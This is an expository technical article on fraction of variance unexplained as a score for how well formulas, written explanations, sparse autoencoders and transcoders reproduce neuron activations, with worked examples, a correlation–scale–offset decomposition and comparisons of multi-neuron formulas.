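# Fraction of Variance Unexplained as a Measure of How Well Interpretable Approximations Reproduce Neuron Activations

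## Neurons, interpretable approximations and the definition of the metric

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how far a set of predictions misses a set of measured values. A score of 0 means the predictions are perfect, and a score of 1 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Statisticians developed FVU for regression. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute internally, use it to measure how much of the variation in neurons' activations a simpler account that a person can follow fails to predict.

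### Neurons and activations

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and researchers usually call the units in the middle of the MLP neurons. In the classic design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the results to get its output. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which the neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly negative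 or strongly positive.

A neuron's wiring hardly matters when scoring an approximation of it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons in words, treats a neuron as a function from an input text to one number. Running the network over ten thousand tokens and recording one neuron's activation on each gives a column of ten thousand numbers. An approximation of the neuron has to produce a second column that matches the first.

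Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Studying the texts that activate a neuron most is sometimes enough to explain it, but an explanation that fits the top twenty examples may fail on all the texts that activate the neuron less. This is the main reason to score explanations over a whole dataset.

### Three kinds of approximation

One kind of interpretable approximation is a formula. It could be a table with one predicted activation per token, or a simple function of the numbers that enter the layer. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, worked out the linear and quadratic polynomials that best match a small network in squared error, and tested them on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Even at the end of training, the quadratic versions explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs,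 which is an FVU below 0.05. (They approximated the outputs of a whole small network, but the scoring works the same way for one neuron.)

Another kind is a written explanation. To turn it into numbers, a language model or a person, called the simulator, reads the explanation and guesses the neuron's activation on each token of some text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, with results like "this neuron activates for military related words". The explanations tracked the real behaviour well for more than 1,000 neurons, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but not for the vast majority.

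A sparse reconstruction approximates many neurons at once, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that rebuilds a vector of activations from a few learned parts. Its encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Each direction, with its strength on each input, is a feature. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the encoder maps vectors of 768 numbers to lists of 8,192. Researchers hope that a person can understand each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and can then understand the whole vector as a sum of a few features.

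A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, explains that an SAE for an MLP reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, whereas a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. A transcoder therefore has to approximate the MLP's computation rather than just re-express its result. Both predict the same vector, so researchers can compare their errors directly.

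### The definition

Write yᵢ for the neuron's true activation on input i, ŷᵢ for the predicted activation, and ȳ for the mean of the true activations over the dataset. Then

FVU = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The numerator is the total squared error of the approximation, and the denominator is the total squared error of predicting ȳ for every input. Dividing both by the number of inputs leaves the ratio unchanged, so FVU is also the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true activations. Versions of FVU for whole vectors of activations differ in how they combine neurons.

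Why the mean, and not zero or some typical value? Because it is the best constant available. For N inputs and any constant c,

Σ (yᵢ − c)² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + N (c − ȳ)²

and the last term vanishes only when c equals ȳ. The mean is therefore the strongest prediction that uses no information about the individual inputs, and anything that beats it must have picked up something about which inputs activate the neuron. Some transcoders start their training from exactly this point. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes setting the output weights to zero and the output constant to the average MLP output, which makes the untrained transcoder a constant function. It begins with an FVU of about 1, and training has to push the number down.

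Dividing by the variance also removes the units. Activations have no natural scale, so a mean squared error of 0.3 could be tiny for one neuron and large for another. If every activation and prediction becomes ten times larger, the squared errors and the variance both grow a hundredfold, and FVU stays the same. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations* cites this scale problem as its reason for reporting explained variance (0.9978 on test images) rather than raw error. *FineScope* (2025) trains its SAEs on an FVU-style loss to make errors comparable across layers. However, FVU is undefined for a neuron that never fires on the chosen data, because its variance is zero, and a neuron that barely varies can have a very high FVU from errors too small to matter.

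### A neuron on ten inputs

For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on eight inputs and 5 on the other two has a mean activation of 1. The eight zeros each differ from the mean by 1 and the two fives by 4, so the denominator is 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, and the variance is 40 / 10 = 4.

| Prediction | Total squared error | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on every input | 40 | 1 |
| 0 on every input | 50 | 1.25 |
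| 5 on one of the two firings, 0 elsewhere | 25 | 0.625 |
| 5 on both firings, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

FVU depends on the total squared error, so an approximation can be exactly right on more inputs and still score worse. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on two of ten inputs and 0 on the other eight. Predicting 0 everywhere is exactly right on eight inputs, but its two errors of 5 give a total squared error of 50. Predicting the mean activation, 1, everywhere is never exactly right, but its eight errors of 1 and two errors of 4 give a total of 40, and therefore a lower FVU. A rule that predicts 5 on one of the two firings and 0 elsewhere is right on nine inputs and still leaves 25/40, or 62.5%, of the variance unexplained. A false alarm adds as much error as a miss in this example, so a rule that predicts 5 on both firings and on one silent input also has an FVU of 0.625.

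The always-zero rule also shows that FVU can exceed 1. An ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term can't score above 1 on the data used to fit it, because it could always predict the mean, but predictions from a simulator, or from an SAE built for other data, can. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and got an FVU of 0.22. When they trained CLIP further on a classification task and applied the same SAE, the FVU rose to 1.28. They describe a score above 1 as worse than a "zero-vector baseline", which isn't quite right under the definition above, because the constant that scores 1 is the mean, and predicting zero can score above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*,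 also found an FVU above 1 when they kept only the most active neurons of an MLP in the language model Gemma 3 4B.

Many papers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 − FVU and is also called "explained variance" or R². FVE can be negative, even though the name R² suggests a square. For example, the always-zero rule has an FVE of −0.25. Some authors use these names for the squared correlation, which differs from FVE whenever the predictions have the wrong scale or average.

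### Noise in biological neurons

Neuroscientists were scoring models of real neurons this way well before anyone used it to evaluate SAEs. *An improved estimator of Variance Explained in the presence of noise* (Haefner and Cumming, 2008) gives 1 minus the ratio above as the traditional measure and explains why it is flawed for neural data. A real neuron's response varies even when the same picture is shown again. A model that takes only the picture as input cannot predict that variation, so the noise lowers even a perfect model's score.

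Noise can greatly reduce the measured fraction of variance explained. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated neurons whose average responses a model predicted perfectly, with 362 stimuli shown four times each and a moderate amount of noise. The squared correlation between model and data averaged 0.67 when it should have been 1. On real data, Haefner and Cumming fitted a standard curve, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, to 109 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The average variance explained was 82% by the traditional formula and 98% after they corrected for noise, so most of the variance the curve had seemed to miss was noise.

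The usual remedy is to repeat stimuli and measure how much the responses vary between repeats. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues showed mice 500 test images ten times each, estimated the noise variance from the repeats, and subtracted it from both the mean squared error and the total variance before dividing the first by the second. With this correction, their neural network model explained 0.73 of the variance in the mouse visual cortex, compared with 0.31 for a simpler classical model. Other researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach. For responses averaged over n trials, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) derives a ceiling of approximately √(V / (V + σ²/n)), where V is the variance of the noise-free response and σ² is the noise variance. If V and σ² are equal,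 the ceiling is 0.71 with one trial and 0.95 with ten.

Artificial neurons don't need this correction, but comparing them with biological neurons on uncorrected scores can reverse the result. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, fitted the same model of shape preference to units of the image classifier AlexNet and to neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area of the macaque brain. On the raw scores, the model fitted the typical unit in most AlexNet layers somewhat better than the typical V4 neuron. Correcting the V4 scores for noise raised their median above that of every AlexNet layer.

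Activations are very nearly noise-free when the text is held fixed. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran language models on identical prompts, changing only how many prompts the hardware processed together. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the three models gave bit-for-bit identical activation vectors at the end of the prompt in at least 99.9% of cases. In bfloat16, a coarser number format, those two models' vectors typically moved by about 1% of their length. The squared change is around one ten-thousandth of the squared length, though it is a larger share of the variance where the mean activation is large. When the models wrote their own continuations in bfloat16, a quarter of the paired runs had diverged by the twentieth token, after which their inputs also differed.

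### The limit set by missing information

An approximation with access to everything the neuron receives could in principle reach an FVU of 0. Many approximations have access to much less. For example, a table with one entry per token uses only the current token, while the neuron may also respond to the text before it.

Suppose that in the ten-input example the current word is "bank" on four inputs, and that the neuron fires on the two about rivers but not on the two about money. A rule that uses only the current word must give all four the same prediction. The best choice is their average, 2.5, which leaves a squared error of 6.25 on each, 25 in total, and an FVU of 0.625. Predicting the full 5 for every "bank" would raise the FVU to 1.25. In general, the lowest FVU a rule can achieve is the variance that remains among inputs that must receive the same prediction, averaged over the data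 and divided by the total variance.

This looks like a noise ceiling but has a different cause, and a researcher can remove it by giving the rule more of the context. The averages themselves are easy to collect. *TopK Language Models* (2025) computes a neuron's mean response to every token in the vocabulary, in order to measure how selective the neuron is. (It divides by the length of the whole corpus and not by the number of times the token occurs, so anyone wanting to use its averages as predictions would have to rescale them first.)

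### What "explained" means

In "variance explained", "explained" means predicted, in the squared-error sense, on the data at hand. It does not mean that whatever the approximation tracks causes the neuron to fire. For example, if a neuron responds to common French words, a rule that predicts high activation wherever a sentence contains accented letters might score quite well on ordinary text. If the accents were removed, the rule would no longer predict high activation, but the neuron might still respond much as before.

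A low FVU also does not mean that anyone understands the neuron. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a language model must work out which of two people a sentence is about to name. An SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activation at the end of the sentence, but the fifteen features that the researchers had interpreted as carrying information about the names explained only 30.7%. Most of the reconstruction came from features that the researchers had not interpreted.

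## How correlation, scale and offset enter the score

For the neuron that fires on two of ten inputs, the rule that misses one firing and the rule that adds a false one both have an FVU of 0.625, but their correlations with the true activations are 0.667 and 0.764 respectively. Correlation measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the neuron's activations. FVU also increases when the predictions vary by the wrong amount or are too high or too low on average, and these errors can be separated exactly with a little algebra.

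### The three terms

Let r be the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Let a be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the standard deviation of the true activations. Let b be the offset, meaning the mean prediction minus the mean true activation, again divided by the true standard deviation. Then

FVU = (1 − r²) + (a − r)² + b²

To derive this, start from the fact that the mean of a list of squares equals the square of the list's mean plus its variance. For the errors ŷᵢ − yᵢ, this gives

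mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

If the predictions have standard deviation σ̂ and the true activations have standard deviation σ, the variance of their difference is σ̂² + σ² − 2rσ̂σ. Dividing everything by σ² gives

FVU = b² + a² + 1 − 2ar

and a² − 2ar is the same as (a − r)² − r², which yields the formula.

None of the terms can be negative, so errors of different kinds never cancel. If the predictions are constant, r is undefined, but the product ar equals the covariance divided by the true variance, so it is zero and the FVU is 1 + b². For this neuron, predicting 0 on every input makes the mean prediction half a standard deviation too low, so the FVU is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

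Economists had this decomposition by the 1960s. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, extended work by Henri Theil and split a forecast's mean squared error into a mean component, a slope component and a residual component. Dividing these by the variance of the outcomes gives b², (a − r)² and 1 − r². Allan Murphy published the version with r, a and b in 1988, in a paper on the skill of weather forecasts. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, took it from Murphy to study models that predict river flow. (Hydrologists' usual score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency or NSE, is 1 − FVU under another name.)

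In the 1969 paper, one forecast of US consumer spending from 1953 to 1963 had a squared correlation of 0.995 with actual spending. However, the forecasters predicted an average of $287.6 billion a year, when the true average was $296.4 billion. This underestimate made up 76% of the mean squared error, and the slope component another 12%. The FVU was therefore about 0.04, more than eight times the 0.005 that the correlation alone would suggest. Mincer and Zarnowitz concluded that r² is "not a generally useful measure of forecasting accuracy".

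### The ten-input neuron, term by term

The neuron has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The table breaks down the FVU for six sets of predictions. The last two sets come from the rule that uses only the current word, which is "bank" in four inputs.

| Prediction | r | a | b | 1 − r² | (a − r)² | b² | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True activation plus 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
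| Half the true activation | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| One firing missed | 0.667 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.556 | 0.007 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| One false firing | 0.764 | 1.146 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.146 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 2.5 on every "bank" | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 5 on every "bank" | 0.612 | 1.225 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Adding 1 to perfect predictions or halving them leaves the correlation at 1. Adding 1 introduces only an offset, while halving introduces a scale error and also an offset, because the neuron's mean activation isn't zero.

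Three of the rules have an FVU of 0.625, but for different reasons. Most of the FVU for the rule with the missed firing comes from imperfect correlation. The rule with the false firing correlates better with the neuron, but its predictions vary too much. The rule that predicts 2.5 on every "bank" has the lowest correlation of the three, but no scale error or offset. Gupta and colleagues point out that, for river models, many combinations of the three components give the same total, so the total alone is an ambiguous way to compare models.

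The offset term also depends on how much the neuron varies. An offset of 1 adds 0.25 to the FVU of this neuron, whose standard deviation is 2, but would add only 0.01 for a neuron whose standard deviation is 10. Gupta and colleagues raise the same concern about rivers with very variable flow, where a model can get the total volume of water badly wrong with little effect on its score. Similarly, if a neuron fires rarely but very strongly, an approximation could be too high on nearly every token and still have a low FVU.

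### Recalibration

Linear recalibration replaces each prediction ŷ with c + dŷ. Choosing c and d to minimize FVU removes the scale error and the offset, leaving an FVU of 1 − r².

The proof follows from the three terms. Multiplying the predictions by a positive number d changes a to da, and adding a constant c can move the mean prediction to any value, but neither changes r. (A negative d flips the sign of r but doesn't change r².) Choosing d = r/a makes the scale term zero, and choosing c so that the mean prediction equals the mean true activation makes the offset term zero, which leaves 1 − r². No other line can do better, because no line can change r². The best line is the ordinary least-squares regression of the true activations on the predictions.

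In the ten-input example, recalibration makes both the shifted and the halved predictions perfect. For the rule with the false firing, the best line changes a prediction of 5 to 3.33, the neuron's average activation on the three inputs where the rule predicts a firing. This lowers FVU from 0.625 to 0.417. For the rule with the missed firing, the line leaves 5 unchanged and raises 0 to 0.56, because the neuron fires on one of the nine inputs where the rule predicts no firing. FVU falls only to 0.556.

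Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a rule that gets the direction wrong can still score well. A rule with r = −0.8 has a recalibrated FVU of 0.36, but only because the fitted line reverses its predictions. If the rule is meant to predict when the neuron fires, it is wrong, and checking the sign of r before squaring it catches the error. Requiring d ≥ 0 also solves the problem, because the best choice for this rule is then d = 0, which predicts the mean and gives an FVU of 1.

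Whether recalibration is fair depends on what the predictions are for, and it is fair when their units are arbitrary. A simulator that rates each token from 0 to 10 has no information about the neuron's actual range, which might be 0 to 3.7, so it would be odd to mark down a written explanation for the difference in scale. Researchers therefore often score written explanations by correlation, as Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

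Scale and offset matter when the approximation has to replace the neuron, because the next layer of the network receives the predicted values themselves. If every value is half what it should be, that layer gets the wrong input even though the correlation is 1. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes ablation scoring, a test of this kind, as the gold standard for written explanations. SAEs and transcoders produce output in the same units as the activations they approximate, so their output should already have the right scale. Researchers can still add the line to the approximation as two extra parameters and report the recalibrated score, provided that the network also receives the recalibrated values.

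Researchers should also choose c and d on data separate from the test data. Computing 1 − r² on the test data amounts to fitting the line to that data. Suppose a researcher fits the line on the ten inputs with the false firing, so that 5 becomes 3.33, and then tests the rule on ten new inputs where it is exactly right. The correlation on the new inputs is 1, so 1 − r² is 0. But the line fitted beforehand predicts 3.33 on both firings, which gives an FVU of 0.14.

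Two parameters are hard to overfit with ten thousand tokens, but many neurons fire on only a handful of those tokens, and those few firings largely determine the slope. Mincer and Zarnowitz had a similar problem with eleven years of data. Even a forecast with no systematic error will appear to have some in a small sample, so they tested whether the offset and slope differed from their ideal values by more than chance would explain.

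### Why the best predictions vary less than the truth

The scale term is smallest when a equals r, so unless the correlation is perfect, the predictions with the lowest squared error vary less than the true activations do.

A good imitation of a neuron can vary less than the neuron does. A rule limited to the current word can do no better than predict 2.5 on every "bank", and those predictions have only 0.61 times the standard deviation of the true activations. Their correlation with the true activations is also 0.61. The ratio of standard deviations equals the correlation for any rule that predicts the average activation of the inputs it can't tell apart.

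Requiring predictions to vary as much as the truth (a = 1) raises FVU from 1 − r² to 2(1 − r) when there is no offset. At a correlation of 0.8 the increase is small, from 0.36 to 0.40. At a correlation of 0.5, FVU rises from 0.75 to 1, so predictions with the right mean and spread have the same squared error as predicting the mean every time. More generally, predictions without an offset do better than predicting the mean only if a is less than 2r.

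Gupta and colleagues consider this a defect of the score, because hydrologists care about floods. For example, they tuned a model of flow in the Pitten River in Austria to minimise squared error. The simulated flow had a correlation of 0.86 with the real flow and 0.90 times its standard deviation. When the simulated flow was higher by one cubic metre per second, the real flow was higher by 0.96 on average, so the simulation was nearly right as a forecast. But when the real flow was higher by one, the simulated flow was higher by only 0.77 on average. The model therefore underestimated the peaks, as least-squares models tend to.

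Regressing the true activations on the predictions gives a slope of r/a, which equals 1 when the scale is optimal for squared error. Regressing the predictions on the true activations gives a slope of ra, which equals r² at that same scale. An approximation with the lowest possible FVU will therefore usually underpredict the neuron's strongest activations, and researchers who look only at those examples may conclude that it has a bug.

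Lin (2016), in *Least Squares Prediction*, a set of course notes, writes out the split used here next to an alternative that treats a = 1 as ideal. Divided by the true variance, the alternative is

FVU = 2a(1 − r) + (1 − a)² + b²

The total is the same, but a rule with a = r now appears to have a scale error, even though rescaling it would only make its FVU worse. Gupta and colleagues also proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score equal to 1 minus the distance from the point where the correlation, the ratio of standard deviations and the ratio of means are all 1. This score makes sense for someone who needs to simulate realistic floods, but it suits neurons less well. The mean activation of a neuron with both positive and negative values can be close to zero, which makes the ratio of means unstable.

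### Squared error and residual variance

Some software computes the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true activations. This looks like FVU, and people describe both as "unexplained variance", but the variance of the errors ignores their mean. The result is

(1 − r²) + (a − r)²

which is FVU without the offset term. An approximation that is too high by exactly 100 on every input gets a perfect score.

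The popular Python library scikit-learn offers both versions. scikit-learn's *r2_score* is 1 − FVU, while scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* is 1 minus the variance of the errors over the variance of the truth. The documentation tries both functions on the true values 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the predictions 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The predictions are too high by 0.25 on average. The squared correlation is different again:

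| Score | Value | Errors it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared correlation | 0.970 | Imperfect correlation |
| *explained_variance_score* | 0.957 | Imperfect correlation and scale |
| *r2_score* | 0.949 | Imperfect correlation, scale and offset |

The gaps are small here because the predictions are good. If every prediction were higher by 10, the squared correlation and *explained_variance_score* would stay the same, but *r2_score* would fall to −13.4. Because *r2_score* penalizes such an offset, scikit-learn's developers recommend it for most purposes.

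The two scores often nearly agree on the training data. A model with a freely adjustable output constant can remove any average error, so least-squares training brings the offset on that data close to zero. On other data, or after someone has modified the network, the mean activation may have moved, and only the score based on squared error will reflect the change.

Both functions take the true values before the predictions. Reversing the order changes the answer, because the denominator becomes the variance of the predictions. For the ten-input neuron and the halved predictions, swapping them raises the FVU from 0.3125 to 1.25. When the true values never vary, scikit-learn by default returns 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for anything else, to keep infinite values out of later calculations. A neuron that never fires on the data can therefore score 0 because of a prediction of 0.00000001.

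### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

Researchers want an SAE to use few features on each input, but ordinary training methods can't directly reduce the number of active features because it changes in whole steps. Early SAEs were instead trained to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all active features multiplied by a fixed weight. The penalty makes many features zero, but it also causes a scale error by making the remaining ones too weak. This effect is called shrinkage or feature suppression.

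Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, explain this with a single feature. Suppose the feature's true strength is g whenever it is present, and the SAE gives it strength f. With a penalty of weight λ, the loss on those inputs is

(g − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = g − λ/2. The SAE subtracts the same amount from the feature however strong it is and however often it appears. If g is 5 and λ is 1, the best f is 4.5. If λ is 5, the best f is 2.5, which gives the halved predictions in the ten-input example. Perfect reconstruction would add a penalty of 25 on each firing, while the halved version adds a squared error of 6.25 and a penalty of 12.5, for a total of 18.75. If the true strength g is below λ/2, the best f is 0 and the feature disappears from the reconstruction.

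Because the amount lost is constant, weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 loses a tenth of its value and a strength of 1 loses half, while zeros stay at zero. No single change of scale and offset restores all three values, so shrinkage can slightly lower the correlation as well as the scale.

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and compared the length (L2 norm) of each reconstructed vector with that of the true one. The reconstructions averaged 84 to 89% of the true length in five layers and 99.5% in the last. They then gave each feature an adjustable multiplier, turned off the penalty and continued training. They kept the encoder fixed so that the same features stayed active. Training the multipliers alone reduced the mean squared error by 6%, and training the decoder's directions and output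 constant as well reduced it by 9%. Statisticians do something similar with the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. They use the penalty to select variables and then refit the model without it.

As the simple theory predicts, features with weaker activations needed larger multipliers (the correlation between the logarithm of strength and the multiplier was −0.71). But features that fired more often also needed larger multipliers (the correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.79), and frequency is not a factor in the theory.

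Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), changed the SAE itself. Their gated SAE has one part that decides which features are active and another that estimates how strong they are, and the L1 penalty applies only to the decision. To measure shrinkage they defined the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number by which one should divide the reconstructions to minimise the squared error. A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. The solution is

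γ = (mean squared length of the reconstruction) / (mean dot product of the reconstruction and the true vector)

For a single neuron, γ is the mean of ŷ² divided by the mean of ŷy. The halved predictions have a γ of 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, as expected. If the predictions and the true activations both have a mean of zero, γ equals a/r, the inverse of the recalibration slope. It is easy to get this wrong by looking for the best multiple of the true vector instead of the best multiple of the reconstruction. The two multipliers correspond to the two regression slopes, and they are inverses only if the reconstruction is the true vector times the same number on every input, as with the halved predictions. Sam Marks pointed out an error in the derivation in an early version of the paper.

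On the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, ordinary SAEs had a γ below 1, which fell further as the penalty grew, while gated SAEs had a γ of about 1. But shrinkage accounted for only a fairly small part of the difference in performance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, fixed its directions and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a little of the gap to the gated SAE, as measured by the effect on the language model's loss rather than by FVU. The gated SAE did better mostly because it had learned better directions, which rescaling can't provide.

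### Small outputs without shrinkage

It is tempting to diagnose shrinkage from the ratio of output length to input length alone. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this: its author proposes a new SAE design, finds a ratio very close to 1, and concludes that the design has little or no feature suppression. But reconstructions with the lowest squared error are shorter than the originals for the same reason that the best predictions have a = r. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that when γ is 1,

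mean squared length of the reconstruction = mean squared length of the true vector − mean squared error

so any imperfect reconstruction without bias must be too short on average.

The rule that misses one firing predicts 5 on one of the two firings and 0 everywhere else, so every nonzero prediction is correct. Its γ is 2.5/2.5 = 1. But the vector of ten predictions is only 71% as long as the vector of ten true activations, because one firing is missing. Multiplying the predictions by 1.41 would make the lengths equal but increase the error.

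Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists measurements for one of them, an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model. The true activation vectors have an average length of 149 and the reconstructions an average length of 138, a ratio of about 0.92. Even though the reconstructions are shorter on average, scaling them all up would not reduce the error, because the relative reconstruction bias is 1.00.

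The reported cosine similarity, which averages 0.92, explains the missing length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. When a reconstruction points in a slightly wrong direction, it comes closest to the true vector if its length is the true length times the cosine, here about 0.92 × 149 = 137. The SAE's output is almost exactly that long, so an overall scale error does not explain why the SAE leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, or why the model's loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05 when the SAE's output replaces the true activations.

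By the same reasoning, a length ratio of 1 does not prove that the scale is good. In the single-neuron formula, predictions with a correlation of 0.9 and no offset have an FVU of 0.19 if a is 0.9, and 0.20 if a is 1. An imperfect SAE whose outputs are on average as long as its inputs is therefore probably making them slightly too long. The same caution applies to Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuned SAEs, whose reconstructions in the first five layers still had only 92 to 98% of the true length after training without the penalty. They suggest that missing features and other encoder errors may account for the remaining gap, and such errors would shorten the best reconstruction even without a penalty.

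## Choosing a formula for many neurons at once

An SAE or transcoder predicts hundreds or thousands of activations for each input, so its score has to combine errors across neurons as well as inputs. Researchers use at least five formulas for this, all called "FVU" or "explained variance", and the same reconstruction can score well under one and badly under another.

### Five formulas

The vector xₙ contains the neurons' true activations on input n, x̂ₙ is its reconstruction, and μ contains the neurons' mean activations. The squared length ‖v‖² of a vector v is the sum of its squared components.

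Pooled FVU adds up the squared errors of every neuron on every input, and divides once at the end:

pooled FVU = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖xₙ − μ‖²

This formula is the single-neuron definition with squared lengths in place of squares. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who posts as StefanHex, compared several of the formulas in a 2025 note and considers this one the sensible choice. Morelli and colleagues use it for their CLIP experiments, and *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses it on rescaled activations from an image generator.

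Input-averaged FVU divides separately for each input and then takes the mean over the N inputs:

input-averaged FVU = (1/N) Σₙ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

StefanHex found this version in SAELens, a library for training and evaluating SAEs, and in the benchmark SAEBench. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only the ratio inside the brackets, as a score for a single image.

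Neuron-averaged FVU is the mean of the ordinary FVUs of the individual neurons. StefanHex lists it as a third option. By default, scikit-learn's *r2_score* averages the scores of multiple outputs in the same way.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a formula that looks almost the same as the input-averaged one:

(1/N) Σₙ ( Var(xₙ − x̂ₙ) / Var(xₙ) )

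But here the variance is across the components of one vector, so it measures how much the neurons differ from each other on a single input rather than how much each neuron varies across inputs.

Finally, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the variance of each neuron's errors over all tokens and divide by the summed variance of the neurons. This is pooled FVU without the offset term. (Apache Spark's *SPARK 9005* is a bug report about the same omission in a data-processing library.)

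All five formulas give different answers on a small example. Suppose that, across four inputs, one neuron has activations 3, −3, 0 and 0, and a second has activations 5, 5, 6 and 4. The approximation is 1 too high on the first neuron for every input and exact on the second.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled FVU | 4 / 20 | 0.20 |
| Input-averaged FVU | (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/1 + 1/1) / 4 | 0.56 |
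| Neuron-averaged FVU | (4/18 + 0/2) / 2 | 0.11 |
| Variance across components | (0.25/1 + 0.25/16 + 0.25/9 + 0.25/4) / 4 | 0.09 |
| Pooled residual variance | 0 / 5 | 0 |

Readers can check which formula a piece of software uses by running its scoring function on these vectors and seeing which number it returns (or 1 minus that number, if it reports variance explained).

### How much each neuron counts

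Pooled FVU is itself an average of the neurons' FVUs, but a weighted one. Each neuron's weight is its share of the total variance.

For example, suppose one neuron has a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 1, and another has a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Their individual FVUs are 0.01 and 0.5. Pooled FVU is 1.5/101, or about 0.015, while neuron-averaged FVU is 0.255. Half of the second neuron's variance is unexplained, and the pooled score gives almost no hint of it. (In real models a single high-variance direction can dominate the pooled score in the same way.)

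I don't think either number is wrong in general, so to speak of "the" FVU of these two neurons would be a mistake.

Pooled FVU is the natural summary when the approximation has to replace the whole activation vector, because an error of a given size moves the vector equally far whichever neuron it falls on. If a researcher claims to have explained the neurons of a layer, each neuron matters equally, and only the neuron-averaged score weights them that way.

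A rotation describes the same vectors with a new set of perpendicular axes. It preserves lengths and distances, so it leaves pooled FVU, input-averaged FVU and pooled residual variance unchanged, but it can change neuron-averaged FVU a lot. Suppose the two neurons above are uncorrelated, and their errors are uncorrelated and average zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each new axis has a variance of 50.5 and a mean squared error of 0.75. The average of the two FVUs falls from 0.255 to 0.015, although the reconstruction is the same. The variance across components also depends on the choice of axes.

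Whether this is a problem depends on where the activations come from. Many SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. Its individual coordinates have no obvious special role, so a score that depends on them is hard to justify. In an MLP's hidden layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are a more natural unit.

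If any neuron never fires, its FVU is undefined, and so is the average across neurons. A single neuron that barely varies can also distort the average. For example, a neuron that fires once in a million tokens might have a variance of 0.0001. A mean squared error of 0.01 would then give it an FVU of 100, which adds 0.1 to the average in a layer of 1,000 neurons. The same error adds almost nothing to pooled FVU.

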